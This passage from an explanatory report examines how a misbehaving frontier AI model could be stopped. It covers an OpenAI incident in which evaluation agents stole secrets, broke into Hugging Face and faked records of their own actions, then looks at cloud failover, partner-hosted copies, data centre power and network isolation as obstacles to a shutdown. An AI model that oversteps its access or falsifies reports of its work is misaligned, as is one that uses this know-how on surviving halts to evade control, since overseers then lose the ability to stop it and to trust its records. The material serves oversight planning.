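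Responders now need a reason to let a run continue, whereas on 27 June the run continued because nobody thought a stop was required. If the rule had covered the alert of 19 July, the deadline would have been 12:33, more than two hours before the agents read the 956 secrets. But it might not have covered that alert, which came from an ordinary security tool and concerned odd requests to Artifactory. Responders only later connected it with ExploitGym. Because people can't pause an activity until they have identified it, OpenAI is building tools that can find and stop evaluations across the company by workload, type of agent or test.

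OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the inference it monitors, though the share varies a good deal between workloads. At that rate, every 100 accelerators running monitored agents would need about 20 more to monitor them. OpenAI requires the monitoring for all tool use by Astra models, and for training and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools.

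OpenAI says its current monitors would have caught the agents' early activity and paged the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI improved its monitoring with this incident in mind, so a new kind of misbehaviour would be a harder test.

The rule still relies on people answering their pagers. OpenAI is working on a system that would end an evaluation if nobody responds within a short time, as a step towards the automatic shutdown it wants for severe cases. The company has also promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

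Alongside the permanent changes, OpenAI temporarily paused other work to give engineers time to strengthen the research systems. Straight after the incident, it stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then reviewed each workload separately before letting it resume. It also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned such run was still on hold on 26 August.

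Other developers may need similar arrangements. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta have both said their models hacked real systems during testing.

### Who has checked the account

Almost everything known about the halt comes from OpenAI. The company hired the security firm CrowdStrike to validate its key findings, but the METR and Redwood investigation did not cover the halt. OpenAI set the period it covered as 26 June to 13 July, which ended six days before the alert. The investigation also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes, the compromise of OpenAI's systems after 13 July, and whether the incident was part of a wider pattern.

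Within those limits the access was good. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full reasoning. They were not paid, but they accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. They had far too much material to read, so they gave most of the analysis to AI agents, which they call often unreliable. Some of the evidence was also false, because agents had faked a record of what they did in about 7% of the transcripts. Wijk and colleagues found only small tests of this technique but could not rule out better-hidden cases. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report, but the investigators say nothing important to their conclusions was lost, except where they note it.

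Greg Casar, a Democratic member of the House of Representatives, had asked OpenAI to release the logs, but it did not. In a letter to the company's chief executive, Casar (2026) objected that "six days of supervised access is not public release" and complained that OpenAI had let evaluations continue after the alerts of 27 June and 5 July. The evaluations did continue after the June alert, but after the July alert they stopped briefly before resuming. Casar also asked about reports that monitoring systems had been disconnected during earlier tests. OpenAI had neither confirmed nor denied those reports. Two of his other questions bear directly on whether the halt was complete. He asked whether OpenAI has identified every unauthorised action its models took, and what became of the credentials and data they stole.

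## Stopping a model across cloud regions and companies

The model that OpenAI halted in July had no customers and ran only in OpenAI's own research systems. A commercial model runs in many data centres, and several companies may operate copies of it. Engineers have built those data centres to keep the service running when part of it breaks, which also makes it harder to halt.

### How a cloud service survives failures

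A cloud company groups its data centres into regions, such as Iowa or Belgium. Each region usually has several zones with separate power and cooling, so a fire in one zone shouldn't stop the others. A company that sells a model worldwide normally keeps a copy of the weights in each region where it runs instances, because fetching a terabyte from another continent would delay every restart. Deleting the weights in one region leaves complete copies in the others.

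Within a region, load balancers spread requests over the instances. They check regularly whether each instance responds and stop sending requests to any that doesn't. Failover does much the same between regions. *Claude at scale on Google Cloud* (Larbi and Nardini, 2026) describes a "global endpoint" for Anthropic's Claude models, a single address that customers anywhere can use. If Google's Iowa region runs short of capacity, the routing software sends requests to Belgium or another region with room, without customers having to change anything. The software would presumably do the same if engineers shut down the Iowa instances on purpose.

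Spare capacity can completely hide a partial halt from users. Suppose a company runs 20 instances of a model in each of ten regions, and demand keeps 140 of the 200 busy. If engineers stop three regions, they shut down 30% of the instances, but users don't notice because the other seven regions can still handle every request.

Cloud engineers also separate the control plane, which takes management commands, from the servers that do the work. BTW Media, a trade publication, explains that applications can continue existing work while the control plane is briefly unavailable, but run into trouble when they need a new server or a change of settings. This suits a bank or a shop but not someone trying to stop a model, because knocking out the control plane leaves the instances running and removes the usual way to stop them.

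Cloud companies prefer to introduce changes one region at a time to limit the damage from a mistake. A halt has to reach every region at once, so it needs a faster path, and a mistake on that path will also reach every region.

### Who can switch off Claude

Anthropic sells its Claude models directly and through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Customers get much the same model from each seller, but different companies run it.

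Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), operates Amazon Bedrock, which sells many developers' models. AWS's *Data protection* explains that Bedrock keeps a separate account for each developer in every region. AWS copies the developer's software into these accounts, which the developer can't access. AWS must also hold the weights, since the software can't answer anything without them. To end an instance on Bedrock, Anthropic has to ask AWS.

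Amazon's customers can also buy Claude Platform on AWS, a separate product that Anthropic operates, according to AWS's comparison of the two. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists two versions on Google Cloud, one managed by Anthropic and one by Google. Microsoft says that Claude in Foundry runs in Microsoft's cloud but Anthropic operates it. Tech Wire Asia (2026) describes a second Foundry route, hosted by Anthropic, for models and features that the Microsoft-hosted version doesn't support yet.

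| Route | Who runs the model and controls its weights | Who else could cut off customers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own apps and programming interface | Anthropic | The owners of the data centres it rents |
| Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic | AWS, which handles billing and most logins |
| Amazon Bedrock | AWS | Nobody outside AWS |
| Google Cloud, Anthropic-managed | Anthropic | Google |
| Google Cloud, Google-managed | Google | Nobody outside Google |
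| Microsoft Foundry | Anthropic | Microsoft, which handles logins and billing |
| Resellers, such as GitHub Copilot | One of the operators above | The reseller |

The last column matters if Anthropic's staff can't act, for instance because an attacker has locked them out. Microsoft could then refuse its customers' logins, but the instances would keep running.

The table suggests an order of calls for an emergency:

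1. Anthropic phones AWS and Google, and names every version of the model and every region.
2. While those companies act, Anthropic refuses requests on all the routes it operates.
3. It tells resellers, whose software might otherwise keep retrying or switch to another supplier of the same model.
4. It contacts any organisation with a copy on an isolated network.
5. Each operator ends its instances, locks its copies of the weights and reports how many instances it stopped.

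The phone calls come first because customers have their own failover. Anthropic tells customers they can run work on more than one platform and switch between them. If Anthropic cut off the model on its own service an hour before AWS did, a customer's program could switch to AWS's Bedrock within seconds and keep using the model for the rest of that hour.

Reserved capacity is easy to overlook when stopping a model. Large customers can buy computing capacity that is set aside for them and isolated from public traffic, which Google calls provisioned throughput. According to Anthropic's *Claude on Google Cloud*, it works only through the addresses of individual regions. An engineer who disabled only the global address that Anthropic recommends to most customers would not stop the model for customers using reserved capacity.

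### Eighteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic had to withdraw Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from all these routes on 12 June 2026, three days after releasing them. The two products use the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of organisations. The US government had learned that Amazon researchers could get around some of Fable 5's safeguards, and barred foreign nationals from using either product. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it withdrew access for everyone.

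The order arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). At 9:01 pm, after reading that statement, the software developer Simon Willison could still use Fable 5. He ran a script that sent the model a greeting about once a minute. The model replied at 9:57 pm, but just over a minute later he got an error message saying that Fable 5 was not available. According to Willison's log (2026), access through Anthropic's own interface lasted 4 hours and 38 minutes after the order.

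Anthropic presumably spent some of that time reading the order and deciding what to do. But it had announced its decision by 9:01 pm, so carrying it out took at least another 58 minutes for this customer. According to a source in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026), the company had 90 minutes to withdraw the model. If the 90 minutes began when the order arrived, Willison kept access for about three hours after the deadline.

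The other companies seem to have acted at about the same time. IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026) reproduces a notice in which AWS says that Anthropic has asked it to revoke access for all users in all regions. The notice is timed 01:26 on 13 June, with no time zone. If that is UTC, AWS posted it at 9:26 pm Eastern, half an hour before Willison lost access. GitHub (2026) suspended Fable 5 in its Copilot coding assistant on 12 June and left the other Claude models running. AWS normally keeps a model on Bedrock for at least 12 months, but that policy evidently didn't prevent an emergency withdrawal.

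Fable 5 stayed off for 18 days. The government lifted its controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored the model on its own services the next day. It had to re-enable access through Amazon, Google and Microsoft separately. Vercel, a web-hosting company that resells access to many models, also brought Fable 5 back on 1 July. In *Claude Fable 5 access restored on AI Gateway*, Zheng (2026) calls it the same model as before, with better classifiers, the programs that screen requests for misuse.

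This is good evidence that companies can withdraw a frontier model from the main American clouds in one evening. It is much weaker evidence about what happened to the running copies. Willison's error message shows only that the front end was refusing his requests, and no company has published how many copies it ended. Somebody was almost certainly running the model during the suspension, because Anthropic was testing its new classifier and let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again after the government approved this on 26 June. The order was about access, so Anthropic had no duty to do more than block it. To stop a model that was dangerous in itself, the companies would also have had to end the running copies and lock the weights.

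### Copies the developer can't reach

The June halt depended on Anthropic being able to reach everyone who ran the model. Anthropic doesn't have that access on military networks. In April 2026 it told a US appeals court that it can't manipulate Claude once the Pentagon has deployed it on classified networks, as Newsday reported. In an earlier filing quoted by AI News (2026), an Anthropic executive wrote that the company "does not maintain any back door or remote 'kill switch'". It can update the model only if both the government and AWS approve.

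Anthropic had an interest in saying so because it was fighting the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk, and a company with no switch can't sabotage a military operation by turning the model off. The claim is still plausible, since an outsider can't send commands to a network with no internet connection.

The Pentagon can remove the model itself. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* reports that replacing one model with another on a classified network takes minutes, but the Pentagon allowed six months to phase out Claude because people who relied on it needed retraining. The Pentagon could act much faster in an emergency, but somebody with access to the network would have to agree that it was an emergency.

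Sovereign clouds, which keep data and control inside one country or bloc, could become a similar gap. AWS runs one in Germany with its own login and management systems and staff who live in the EU, so a command in the ordinary AWS cloud wouldn't reach it. The June halt has made such arrangements more attractive. Nolan reports that the former French prime minister Édouard Philippe responded by warning that others can unplug any infrastructure they control. Each country that acts on this warning adds another operator that must be contacted to stop a model, and that operator may refuse.

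### Three accidental shutdowns

Accidents have come close to switching off a whole cloud, though nobody has done it on purpose as a test. The three accidents below are well documented. AWS publishes a report after every event that broadly and significantly affects customers. As of July 2026, the latest on its list was the October 2025 outage.

| | Facebook, 4 October 2021 | Google Cloud, 12 June 2025 | AWS, 19–20 October 2025 |
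|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A maintenance command | A policy record with blank fields | Two copies of a program interfering with each other |
| Spread | All of Facebook's services worldwide | Every region | One region, with some login failures elsewhere |
| Duration | About 6 hours | 3 hours, or up to 7 for some products | 14½ hours |
| What kept running | The servers, cut off from users | Existing virtual machines and data streams | Existing virtual machines |

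Facebook's engineers ran a command to check the capacity of the backbone, the network that links the company's data centres. According to the company, the command disconnected the whole backbone, and a bug in the tool that should have blocked it let it through. Facebook's name servers, which translate names such as facebook.com into numerical addresses, automatically withdraw from the internet when they can't reach the data centres. They all withdrew at once, so nobody could reach them even though they still worked.

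In May 2025 Google installed new code for checking customers' quotas, one region at a time. Nothing went wrong then, because the faulty part ran only when it met a certain kind of policy record. On 12 June an automated update added such a record with some fields blank, and the databases copied it around the world within seconds, according to the incident report that Willison (2025) quotes. Service Control, the program that authorises requests to Google's cloud, then crashed repeatedly in every region.

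The new code did have a "red-button" for turning off the faulty part, according to a copy of the report on Ventrata's status page. Google says its engineers found the cause within 10 minutes and had applied the red button everywhere within 40. Most regions recovered in about two hours. Iowa took longer because its policy database became overloaded, according to TrustLayer's *Google Cloud Major Outage*, a copy of Google's first report. That report says the whole incident lasted three hours, while Cyber Security News' *Google Massive Cloud Outage Linked to API Management System* says some services were down for up to seven hours.

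The AWS outage began in northern Virginia with DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services use. A program keeps the database's address records up to date, and three copies of the program run independently so that one failure won't matter. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes how one copy fell behind and overwrote a new set of addresses with an old one. A second copy then deleted the old set in a routine clean-up. This left the database with no address, and the automatic repair failed. Engineers found the cause in 50 minutes and restored the addresses after 2 hours and 37 minutes.

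The rest of the recovery took almost 12 hours. The system that starts virtual machines, which are rented slices of a server, had fallen so far behind that its tasks expired before it could finish them. AWS had no established procedure for clearing the backlog and had to work one out. The failure also disrupted other services widely. For example, callers to companies that use Amazon's call-centre service heard busy tones or error messages.

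### Using a shared dependency on purpose

In all these outages, healthy servers became useless because something they depended on had failed. Facebook lost its network and its DNS records, Google lost its permission checks, and AWS lost the address of one database. Redundancy gave little protection because every copy depended on the same thing.

A developer could build a halt by making each front end, in every region, read a short record of disabled models before it accepts a request. Google's outage suggests that such a record could spread worldwide in seconds, and Google's red button suggests that engineers can use a switch built in advance even while the system around it is crashing. The record should be able to disable only the models it names. Engineers would also need to test what happens when the record is blank or damaged, because Google's outage started with such a record.

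Partner clouds would have to read the record too. AWS and Google may not want another company to have a switch inside their systems, and they could reasonably ask for a person to confirm each use, which would bring back some of the delay.

Breaking a shared dependency without preparation is much riskier, because it can lock engineers out. Facebook's internal tools relied on the name records that had vanished, and its separate emergency network was also down. The company sent people to the data centres, but strict security slowed their entry, and once they were inside, the work took longer because the equipment is designed to be hard to alter.

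AWS had a milder version of the problem. It had to repair some of its own internal tools before it could continue the recovery. Some customers couldn't log in to the management website, including some who were trying to manage other regions. Customers also couldn't open a support case for almost three hours. The support system had moved to another region as planned, but a faulty account check then blocked legitimate users. A developer who needed AWS to stop a model that night would have had to phone someone at the company.

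### An outage is not a halt

The servers stayed on during all of these outages. Facebook noticed that the power use of individual data centres had fallen by tens of megawatts because the machines were doing so little work. Engineers brought the services back gradually because they feared that a sudden surge would damage electrical systems.

An AI model cut off from its users in this way would sit idle with its weights still in memory, unless something could still reach it. AWS says customers couldn't make new connections to the database, which leaves open whether existing connections kept working. An agent that was already connected to a model or had stored its numerical address could keep using it after the name disappeared.

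The AWS outage could even have made it harder to stop a model. AWS's management system can change the state of virtual machines only if the physical server they run on has a current registration with it. These registrations depended on the failed database, so they gradually expired. The virtual machines kept running, but a customer's normal command to stop one might not have worked until AWS had renewed the registrations, more than five and a half hours after the outage began. Someone logged in to the virtual machine could probably still have ended the program.

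Outages also don't test whether copies can be kept off, since everyone involved is trying to restore the service. Some of that work is automatic. During the AWS outage, a data-analysis service called Redshift kept trying to replace servers whose credentials had expired. The replacements couldn't start, so the requests piled up, and the software resumed working through them when virtual machines became available again. An orchestrator might do the same with a model's instances, so engineers who cut off a model by disabling a shared system should change the orchestrator's settings and cancel any waiting restarts before they bring that system back.

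## Cutting a data centre's power and network links

Cutting the power stops any model, whatever its software is doing, because accelerators without electricity stop almost at once and lose everything in their memory, including the weights they hold. Operators might need to do this if they had lost control of the orchestrator or no longer trusted their own commands. But engineers design data centres to survive power failures, and those precautions work just as well against a deliberate cut.

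### From the grid to the rack

Electricity reaches a large site over high-voltage lines, usually at least two in case one fails. Transformers lower the voltage in stages, and switchgear, a set of large switches and circuit breakers, divides the supply among the buildings. The current then passes through an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), which normally contains batteries, and reaches the racks through distribution units with smaller breakers. Most servers have two power supplies on separate feeds, so opening the breaker on one feed leaves the server running on the other.

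Backup generators connect ahead of the UPS. If the grid supply fails, the UPS batteries take over instantly. The generators start automatically and a switch connects them, often in less than a minute.

The UPS may be a few big machines or thousands of small ones. NERC sets reliability standards for the North American grid, and its *Incident Review* gives typical sizes of 2 to 5 MW for central units and 3 to 4 kW for units in the racks. A site that draws 100 MW would need at least 20 large units or about 25,000 small ones. Some sites use a heavy flywheel instead of batteries to keep a generator turning for the few seconds that a diesel engine needs to start.

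Opening the breakers between a central uninterruptible power supply (UPS) and the racks stops the machines immediately, whereas opening a breaker between the grid and the UPS starts the backup generators.

### Two large tests in Virginia

Grid faults have caused many data centres to lose their normal supply at once. On 10 July 2024, a lightning arrester, which protects a power line from surges, failed on a 230 kV line in northern Virginia. Automatic equipment kept trying to switch the line back on, causing six voltage dips within 82 seconds. The longest dip lasted only 66 thousandths of a second, but the grid lost about 1,500 MW of demand, all of it from data centres.

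Data centre owners told NERC that their own controls had moved the load to backup power. The utilities had not disconnected any of it. Many sites count disturbances and typically switch to backup after three within a minute, then stay on it until someone reconnects them by hand. In this case, the third dip came 16 seconds after the first. About 1,260 MW of load then left the grid for hours, while the computers presumably kept running.

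A bigger case followed on 22 July 2026, when a mechanical failure took another Virginia line out of service. About 3,800 MW of data centre load moved to backup generation, according to PJM, which runs the grid in Virginia and much of the eastern United States. It was the largest such event PJM had seen. If a utility deliberately disconnected a data centre, the load would likewise disappear from the utility's meters while the models kept running on backup generation.

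### How long a 100 MW site can carry on

If somebody cuts a data centre's grid supply and its generators fail to start, the site has only its batteries. BEA-RI's *Rapport d’enquête sur l’incendie au sein du centre de stockage de données* (2022), a French government investigation of a data centre fire in Strasbourg, estimated that the batteries there lasted about 20 minutes. Running a site that draws 100 MW, including its cooling, for that long would take about 33 MWh of stored energy. Many sites have only about five minutes' worth, or roughly 8 MWh at that load, because the batteries only need to last until the generators take over.

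If the generators do start, the limit is fuel. A litre of diesel holds about 10 kWh, and a large generator turns roughly 40% of that into electricity, so each litre yields about 4 kWh. The site needs 100,000 kWh every hour, so it burns about 25,000 litres an hour. The Uptime Institute's widely used data centre ratings require at least 12 hours of fuel on site, or 300,000 litres. A site with 48 hours of fuel would hold 1.2 million litres. Once the stored fuel runs out, the site depends on deliveries. A road tanker carries around 30,000 litres, so one tanker every 72 minutes would keep the site running indefinitely.

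Backup batteries last longer if engineers have already stopped the model's work, because idle accelerators draw much less power. An operator who blocks all requests to the model and then waits for the batteries to run down may wait several times longer than the batteries were designed to last.

Backup equipment can also fail early. Malik (2026) reports in *AI's volatile power demand is damaging its own data centers* that rapid swings in AI computing have worn out some batteries within months or even weeks. Cutting grid power at such a site might stop the machines sooner than expected, but planners could not rely on this.

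### Four ways to cut the power

| Method | Who can do it | When the machines stop | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the grid supply | The utility or site staff | After 12 to 48 hours, or never if fuel keeps arriving | The backup system does its job |
| Block the generators, then cut the grid supply | Site staff, perhaps with the utility | When the batteries are empty, typically 5 to 20 minutes at full load | One missed generator can keep part of the site on |
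| Open breakers after the UPS, hall by hall | Site electricians | At once in each hall | It takes trained people, and they must open both feeds |
| Press the emergency power-off button | Anyone who can reach it | Within seconds | It usually covers one room, and many sites have none |

Staff must disable the backup generators before cutting grid power, because the generators start within seconds of losing it. Large diesel generators produce about 3 MW each, so a 100 MW site needs at least 34, plus spares. Staff can press the stop button on each one, or disable them together from the control room if the site has a control for that.

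Going hall by hall is the most precise method. Staff can shut down the halls that run the model, leave other customers' halls running, and keep the cooling on while the equipment cools down. If a site has ten halls and a team needs ten minutes to open and padlock the breakers in each, one team would take 100 minutes and five teams would take 20. Servers in racks with their own batteries will run for a few more minutes unless someone switches the batteries off too.

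### The emergency power-off button

A data centre's emergency power-off button is its closest equivalent to a factory's main switch. In the United States, Article 645 of the National Electrical Code requires a way to disconnect all the electronic equipment in a computer room, or in one marked zone of it, along with the cooling that serves only that space. Staff and firefighters must be able to reach the controls during a fire. If the room contains an uninterruptible power supply, the shutoff must also disconnect its batteries from the equipment they supply.

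But Article 645 is optional. It allows more flexible wiring, for example under raised floors, if the operator installs disconnection controls. An operator who follows the ordinary wiring rules doesn't need them. The code also exempts certain critical sites if they have smoke detection, fire suppression and trained staff on duty around the clock who can cut the power by an approved procedure.

Many operators prefer not to have an emergency power-off button, because a visitor can mistake it for the door release and one accidental press shuts down a whole room. Operators who must have one often put it under a cover, sometimes with an alarm that sounds when somebody lifts the cover. These precautions delay an emergency responder by only a few seconds.

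Size is a bigger problem, because a 100 MW site may have dozens of rooms, each with its own power-off button that cuts power only to that room. The generators may also keep running, ready to supply the room again once someone resets the system.

### What happened when fire crews needed the power off

Firefighters want the electricity off before they spray large amounts of water, so some of the few emergency power cuts with recorded times happened during fires. The best record comes from OVH's data centre in Strasbourg, a site much smaller than 100 MW, where a fire broke out in the UPS and battery rooms at 00:35 on 10 March 2021.

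| Time | Event | Time since the order |
|---|---|---|
| 00:58 | Order to cut the site's power | – |
| 01:13 | OVH cuts backup power to the burning building | 15 min |
| 01:28 | OVH cuts backup power to three other buildings | 30 min |
| 01:50 | The utility cuts the supply at a substation outside the site | 52 min |
| 02:14 | The burning building still has current | 1 h 16 min |
| 02:30 | The site is electrically safe, by the investigators' estimate | 1 h 32 min |
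| 03:28 | The site has no current, according to the account of the fire service's work | 2 h 30 min |

The site had no easily accessible main power cut-off. The utility's crew arrived at 01:27 but did not get permission to switch off the supply at the site's own substations, which were close to the fire. They had to cut it remotely from further upstream. OVH's staff had to disable the generators, which would otherwise have started automatically. Nobody knew exactly how long the batteries would last.

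A planned halt should be faster than one during a fire, since electricians could reach the substations safely. But BEA-RI's investigators blamed much of the delay on problems that a fire doesn't cause. They found no emergency procedure for cutting the power and no simple way to disable all the backup equipment. They recommended that OVH write and practise the missing procedure.

In 2026, fire crews in the United Arab Emirates cut all power to an AWS data centre after a drone strike. Fortune (2026) reports that on 1 March, during the war between Iran and the United States and Israel, drones directly struck two AWS sites in the country and another landed near a third site, in Bahrain. At one of the UAE sites, "the fire department shut off power to the facility and generators", according to an AWS notice quoted in 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*.

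AWS has not said how long it took to cut the power. Khaleej Times' *Amazon data centre in UAE confirms fire incident, services impacted* puts the strike at about 4:30 pm local time, and at 9:41 pm AWS was still waiting for permission to switch the power back on. So an outside authority can turn off a large cloud company's data centre and keep it off without touching the company's software. AWS advised customers to move their work to other regions, so the cut did not stop that work everywhere.

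The UAE region stayed badly disrupted for much longer. At the end of April, Amazon expected recovery to take several more months, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026). Damage from the strikes caused this delay, so we can learn little from it about how hard it is to recover from a power cut.

### Heat and the cost of a rushed shutdown

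On 26 September 2025, a fire broke out at a South Korean government data centre in Daejeon while workers were moving UPS batteries. The cooling then stopped working properly, and officials feared that the servers would overheat. The Asia Business Daily's *Proactive Shutdown to Safeguard Information Systems* reports that 647 government systems went down. The fire directly hit the room that held 96 of them, and officials switched off the other 551 as a precaution, according to Asia News Network's *South Korean government struggles to restore services after data centre blaze*.

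South Korea's Board of Audit and Inspection (BAI) found that staff did not cut power to the computer room before firefighters arrived, although the centre's manual called for it. Workers had also dismantled battery racks without fully disconnecting them, Financial News' *BAI* (2026) reports. The day after the fire, a vice minister had said that the battery where it began was already disconnected. Anyone who has to cut the power needs to measure whether a circuit is live, because people on site can be wrong about it.

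Cutting off cooling is another way to force machines off, because modern servers slow down and then switch themselves off when they get too hot. On 29 August 2025, the failure of one UPS stopped every chiller and water pump in a data centre at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York. The room overheated and staff began shutting down computers to reduce the load, according to the laboratory's *Time Meeting 9-02-2025* (2025). Cutting off cooling is a poor choice if somebody can reach the breakers, because heat can damage servers before they switch off and it affects every machine in the room.

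An abrupt cut can also damage equipment. In Daejeon, staff had no time to follow the normal shutdown sequence. The centre's director said this stressed components, and staff sometimes had to replace parts before systems would restart. Four days after the fire, with more than 700 people working on the recovery, 87 of the 647 systems were back, according to The Asia Business Daily's *87 Administrative Systems Restored*.

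Full recovery took 95 days, and the auditors put the total damage, including social costs, at 351.1 billion won, according to The Korea Times' *Subcontracting to unlicensed firms blamed for last year's data center fire* (2026). The rushed power-off does not account for all of this, because fire and smoke had damaged equipment and the auditors found that the centre had no proper plan for which systems to restore first. For an AI company, a few broken parts in each hall would be a small loss if the shutdown stopped a dangerous model.

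The power has to stay off even if someone tries to restore it. Many operators set servers to start automatically when electricity returns, and the orchestrator would then reload the model unless engineers had already changed its settings. Electricians normally put a padlock and a name tag on an open breaker while they work on a circuit, and the same method would keep a hall's power off.

### Sites with their own power plants

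Some AI sites generate their main supply with gas turbines or engines, and cutting the grid supply can't shut down a site that takes no electricity from the grid. Staff can stop the turbines or engines, or the gas company can close the pipeline valve. The turbines stop soon after the gas pressure falls, and the batteries then run down within minutes. A site that also has diesel generators could keep running until their fuel ran out.

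Gas plants are sensitive to sudden changes in demand. Several people in the industry told Malik that parts had broken off small gas engines at data centres. One person described cracks in the turbines at Colossus in Memphis, where batteries now smooth the swings in demand. Those problems came from demand that rises and falls repeatedly, sometimes within seconds, and a single shutdown should cause far less wear. Still, a turbine that suddenly loses its load speeds up until its protection system stops it, so staff should reduce the load in steps if they have time.

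### Cutting the network

A site's operator can also leave the electricity on and disconnect the building from all outside networks. To prevent accidental disconnection, a large data centre usually has fibre from several carriers, which enters the building at different points so that a single digger can't sever every cable. Cloud companies also have private links between their sites that bypass the public internet.

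| Link | Who can cut it | What a cut can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Carrier fibre | The carrier, or site staff in the rooms where cables enter | Another carrier's cable on a different route |
| Private fibre to other data centres | The cloud company or the cable's owner | A second private route |
| Management network | The site's network engineers | A mobile modem with its own connection |
| Satellite terminal | Site staff or the satellite company | A terminal that nobody recorded |

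The quickest way to cut a data centre's network links is to disable the connections on the routers at the edge of the site. This takes seconds if the engineers still control the routers. If they don't, they can unplug the cables in the entry rooms, which takes minutes once they are inside, as long as the cables are labelled correctly. Cutting the cables outside takes longer to reverse and may miss an unmapped route.

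Engineers should disconnect the management network only after using it to switch off the servers and checking that they are off. This network is meant to let engineers reach a server when the main network has failed, through a small extra computer inside each server that can switch the rest of it on or off. If engineers cut it first, they lose the ability to switch off thousands of servers remotely. They should still disconnect it afterwards, because an intruder who controlled it could switch the servers back on. The management network can also fail along with the main one, as Facebook's did in 2021.

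A slow link that has been forgotten would delay the theft of a large model, but somebody could still use the model through it. The compressed version of Mistral Large 4 takes up about 500 GB. It could leave the building in 40 seconds on a fibre link that carries 100 gigabits a second, but would take about 44 hours through a small satellite terminal, which might upload 25 megabits a second. An instruction to an agent is only a few hundred bytes and would get through on either link almost instantly.

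### What isolation achieves when the machines stay on

If every link is down, customers can't use the model, and agents whose programs run elsewhere can't call it. The weights can't leave over the network, and agents running inside the data centre can't attack outside systems. Cutting the links would have contained much of what OpenAI's agents did in July, since they needed the internet to reach Hugging Face.

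Work inside a data centre can continue after its network links are cut. A training run can carry on for days if its data is stored locally, and an agent can keep working if its program, tools and model are all in the same building. If OpenAI's agents and the server that carried their messages had been at the same isolated site, the agents could have continued to coordinate.

Isolation also leaves every instance running and able to respond as soon as someone reconnects a cable, so it is a good first step but not enough on its own. It can take effect much faster than opening breakers across a large site, does little harm to the equipment and keeps evidence that a power cut would erase. Staff can then shut the halls down one at a time without worrying that the model is still acting on the outside world.

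### What grid operators can switch off

Texas has given its grid operator, ERCOT, unusually clear powers over data centres. The governor signed Senate Bill 6 in June 2025. Its "kill switch" lets ERCOT disconnect large users remotely when the grid is under extreme stress, according to Inside Climate News' *Texas Grid Operators and Regulators Iron Out New Rules for Data Centers*. The text of the law, in Counsel Stack's *Large Load Demand Management Service*, requires the local utility to arrange for any equipment this needs before connecting the customer.

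The power to cut customers off applies only to sites that connected after 31 December 2025, take electricity at transmission voltage and are not classed as critical, according to the law firm Butler Snow. A separate part of the law, on how new sites connect, covers those that draw 75 MW or more, though the state's regulator may lower that figure, according to Foley & Lardner's *Senate Bill 6 Positions Texas to Better Manage Large Electrical Loads*. The regulator published a draft of the detailed connection rules in March 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Texas Senate Bill 6 Update*. Both parts would cover the 100 MW site in the example above if it connected this year.

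A data centre with on-site generators and enough fuel can keep running after ERCOT disconnects it from the grid. Before ERCOT starts cutting customers off, it can have utilities tell large sites with backup generators to reduce their demand. But the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6* lets those sites either run the generators or use less electricity, so a data centre can obey the order without turning off any servers. ERCOT also cannot cut the power to a site that was never on its grid.

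The regulator's first order on a data centre next to its own power source was stricter. It covered Crusoe Load Two, which is beside a wind farm. The law firm White & Case explains that in a transmission emergency the data centre must disconnect completely from the grid when ERCOT tells it to, and the wind farm must make all its output available to ERCOT. The data centre therefore can't rely on the wind farm for power then, but having to leave the grid doesn't by itself stop it from using other generators.

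The developer, Crusoe, and the site's planned operator, Ensign, objected that taking the whole site offline was disproportionate. The regulator decided that the grid's needs came before concerns about individual data centres' hardware. ERCOT should give 60 minutes' notice "when practicable", and the operator may volunteer to respond within 10 minutes, according to Utility Dive. These times suit a power shortage that ERCOT can predict. Ten minutes would also be quick for shutting down a dangerous model, but the law gives ERCOT these powers to protect the grid, and ERCOT cannot tell which site runs which model.

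### From one site to many

The largest AI sites now draw as much electricity as a city. A September 2026 ranking by the research group Epoch AI, *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, lists Colossus 2 as the largest in operation, with 946 MW of computing equipment. Malik compares a gigawatt site's electricity use with Boston's and reports that some planned campuses are more than five times that size.

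Nobody seems to have published a complete count of large AI sites, but power figures give a rough upper limit. Malik reports that NERC evaluated a little over 33 GW of working data centres in the United States. If all of that capacity were in 100 MW sites, there would be about 330 of them. The number of large AI sites in that group must be lower, because some sites are much bigger and many data centres do mostly other work. A team could visit a few hundred sites, but smaller data centres can also run a model.

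The grid can cope with losing one of these sites. In July 2026 it lost about four times as much demand as Colossus 2's computing equipment draws, and PJM brought supply and demand back within its limits in nine minutes. But the first data centres to disconnect removed 2,970 MW of demand, which raised the grid's voltage. The high voltage then made other data centres switch to backup power, removing another 1,099 MW.

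The same could happen if a government ordered several neighbouring sites off the grid at once. Data centres outside the order might switch to their own generators, and the grid operator could then no longer cut their power. Disconnecting all 33 GW at once would be nearly nine times the July loss, though spread over a much wider area. Telling grid operators in advance and disconnecting sites in groups would be far safer, because power stations could reduce their output as demand falls.

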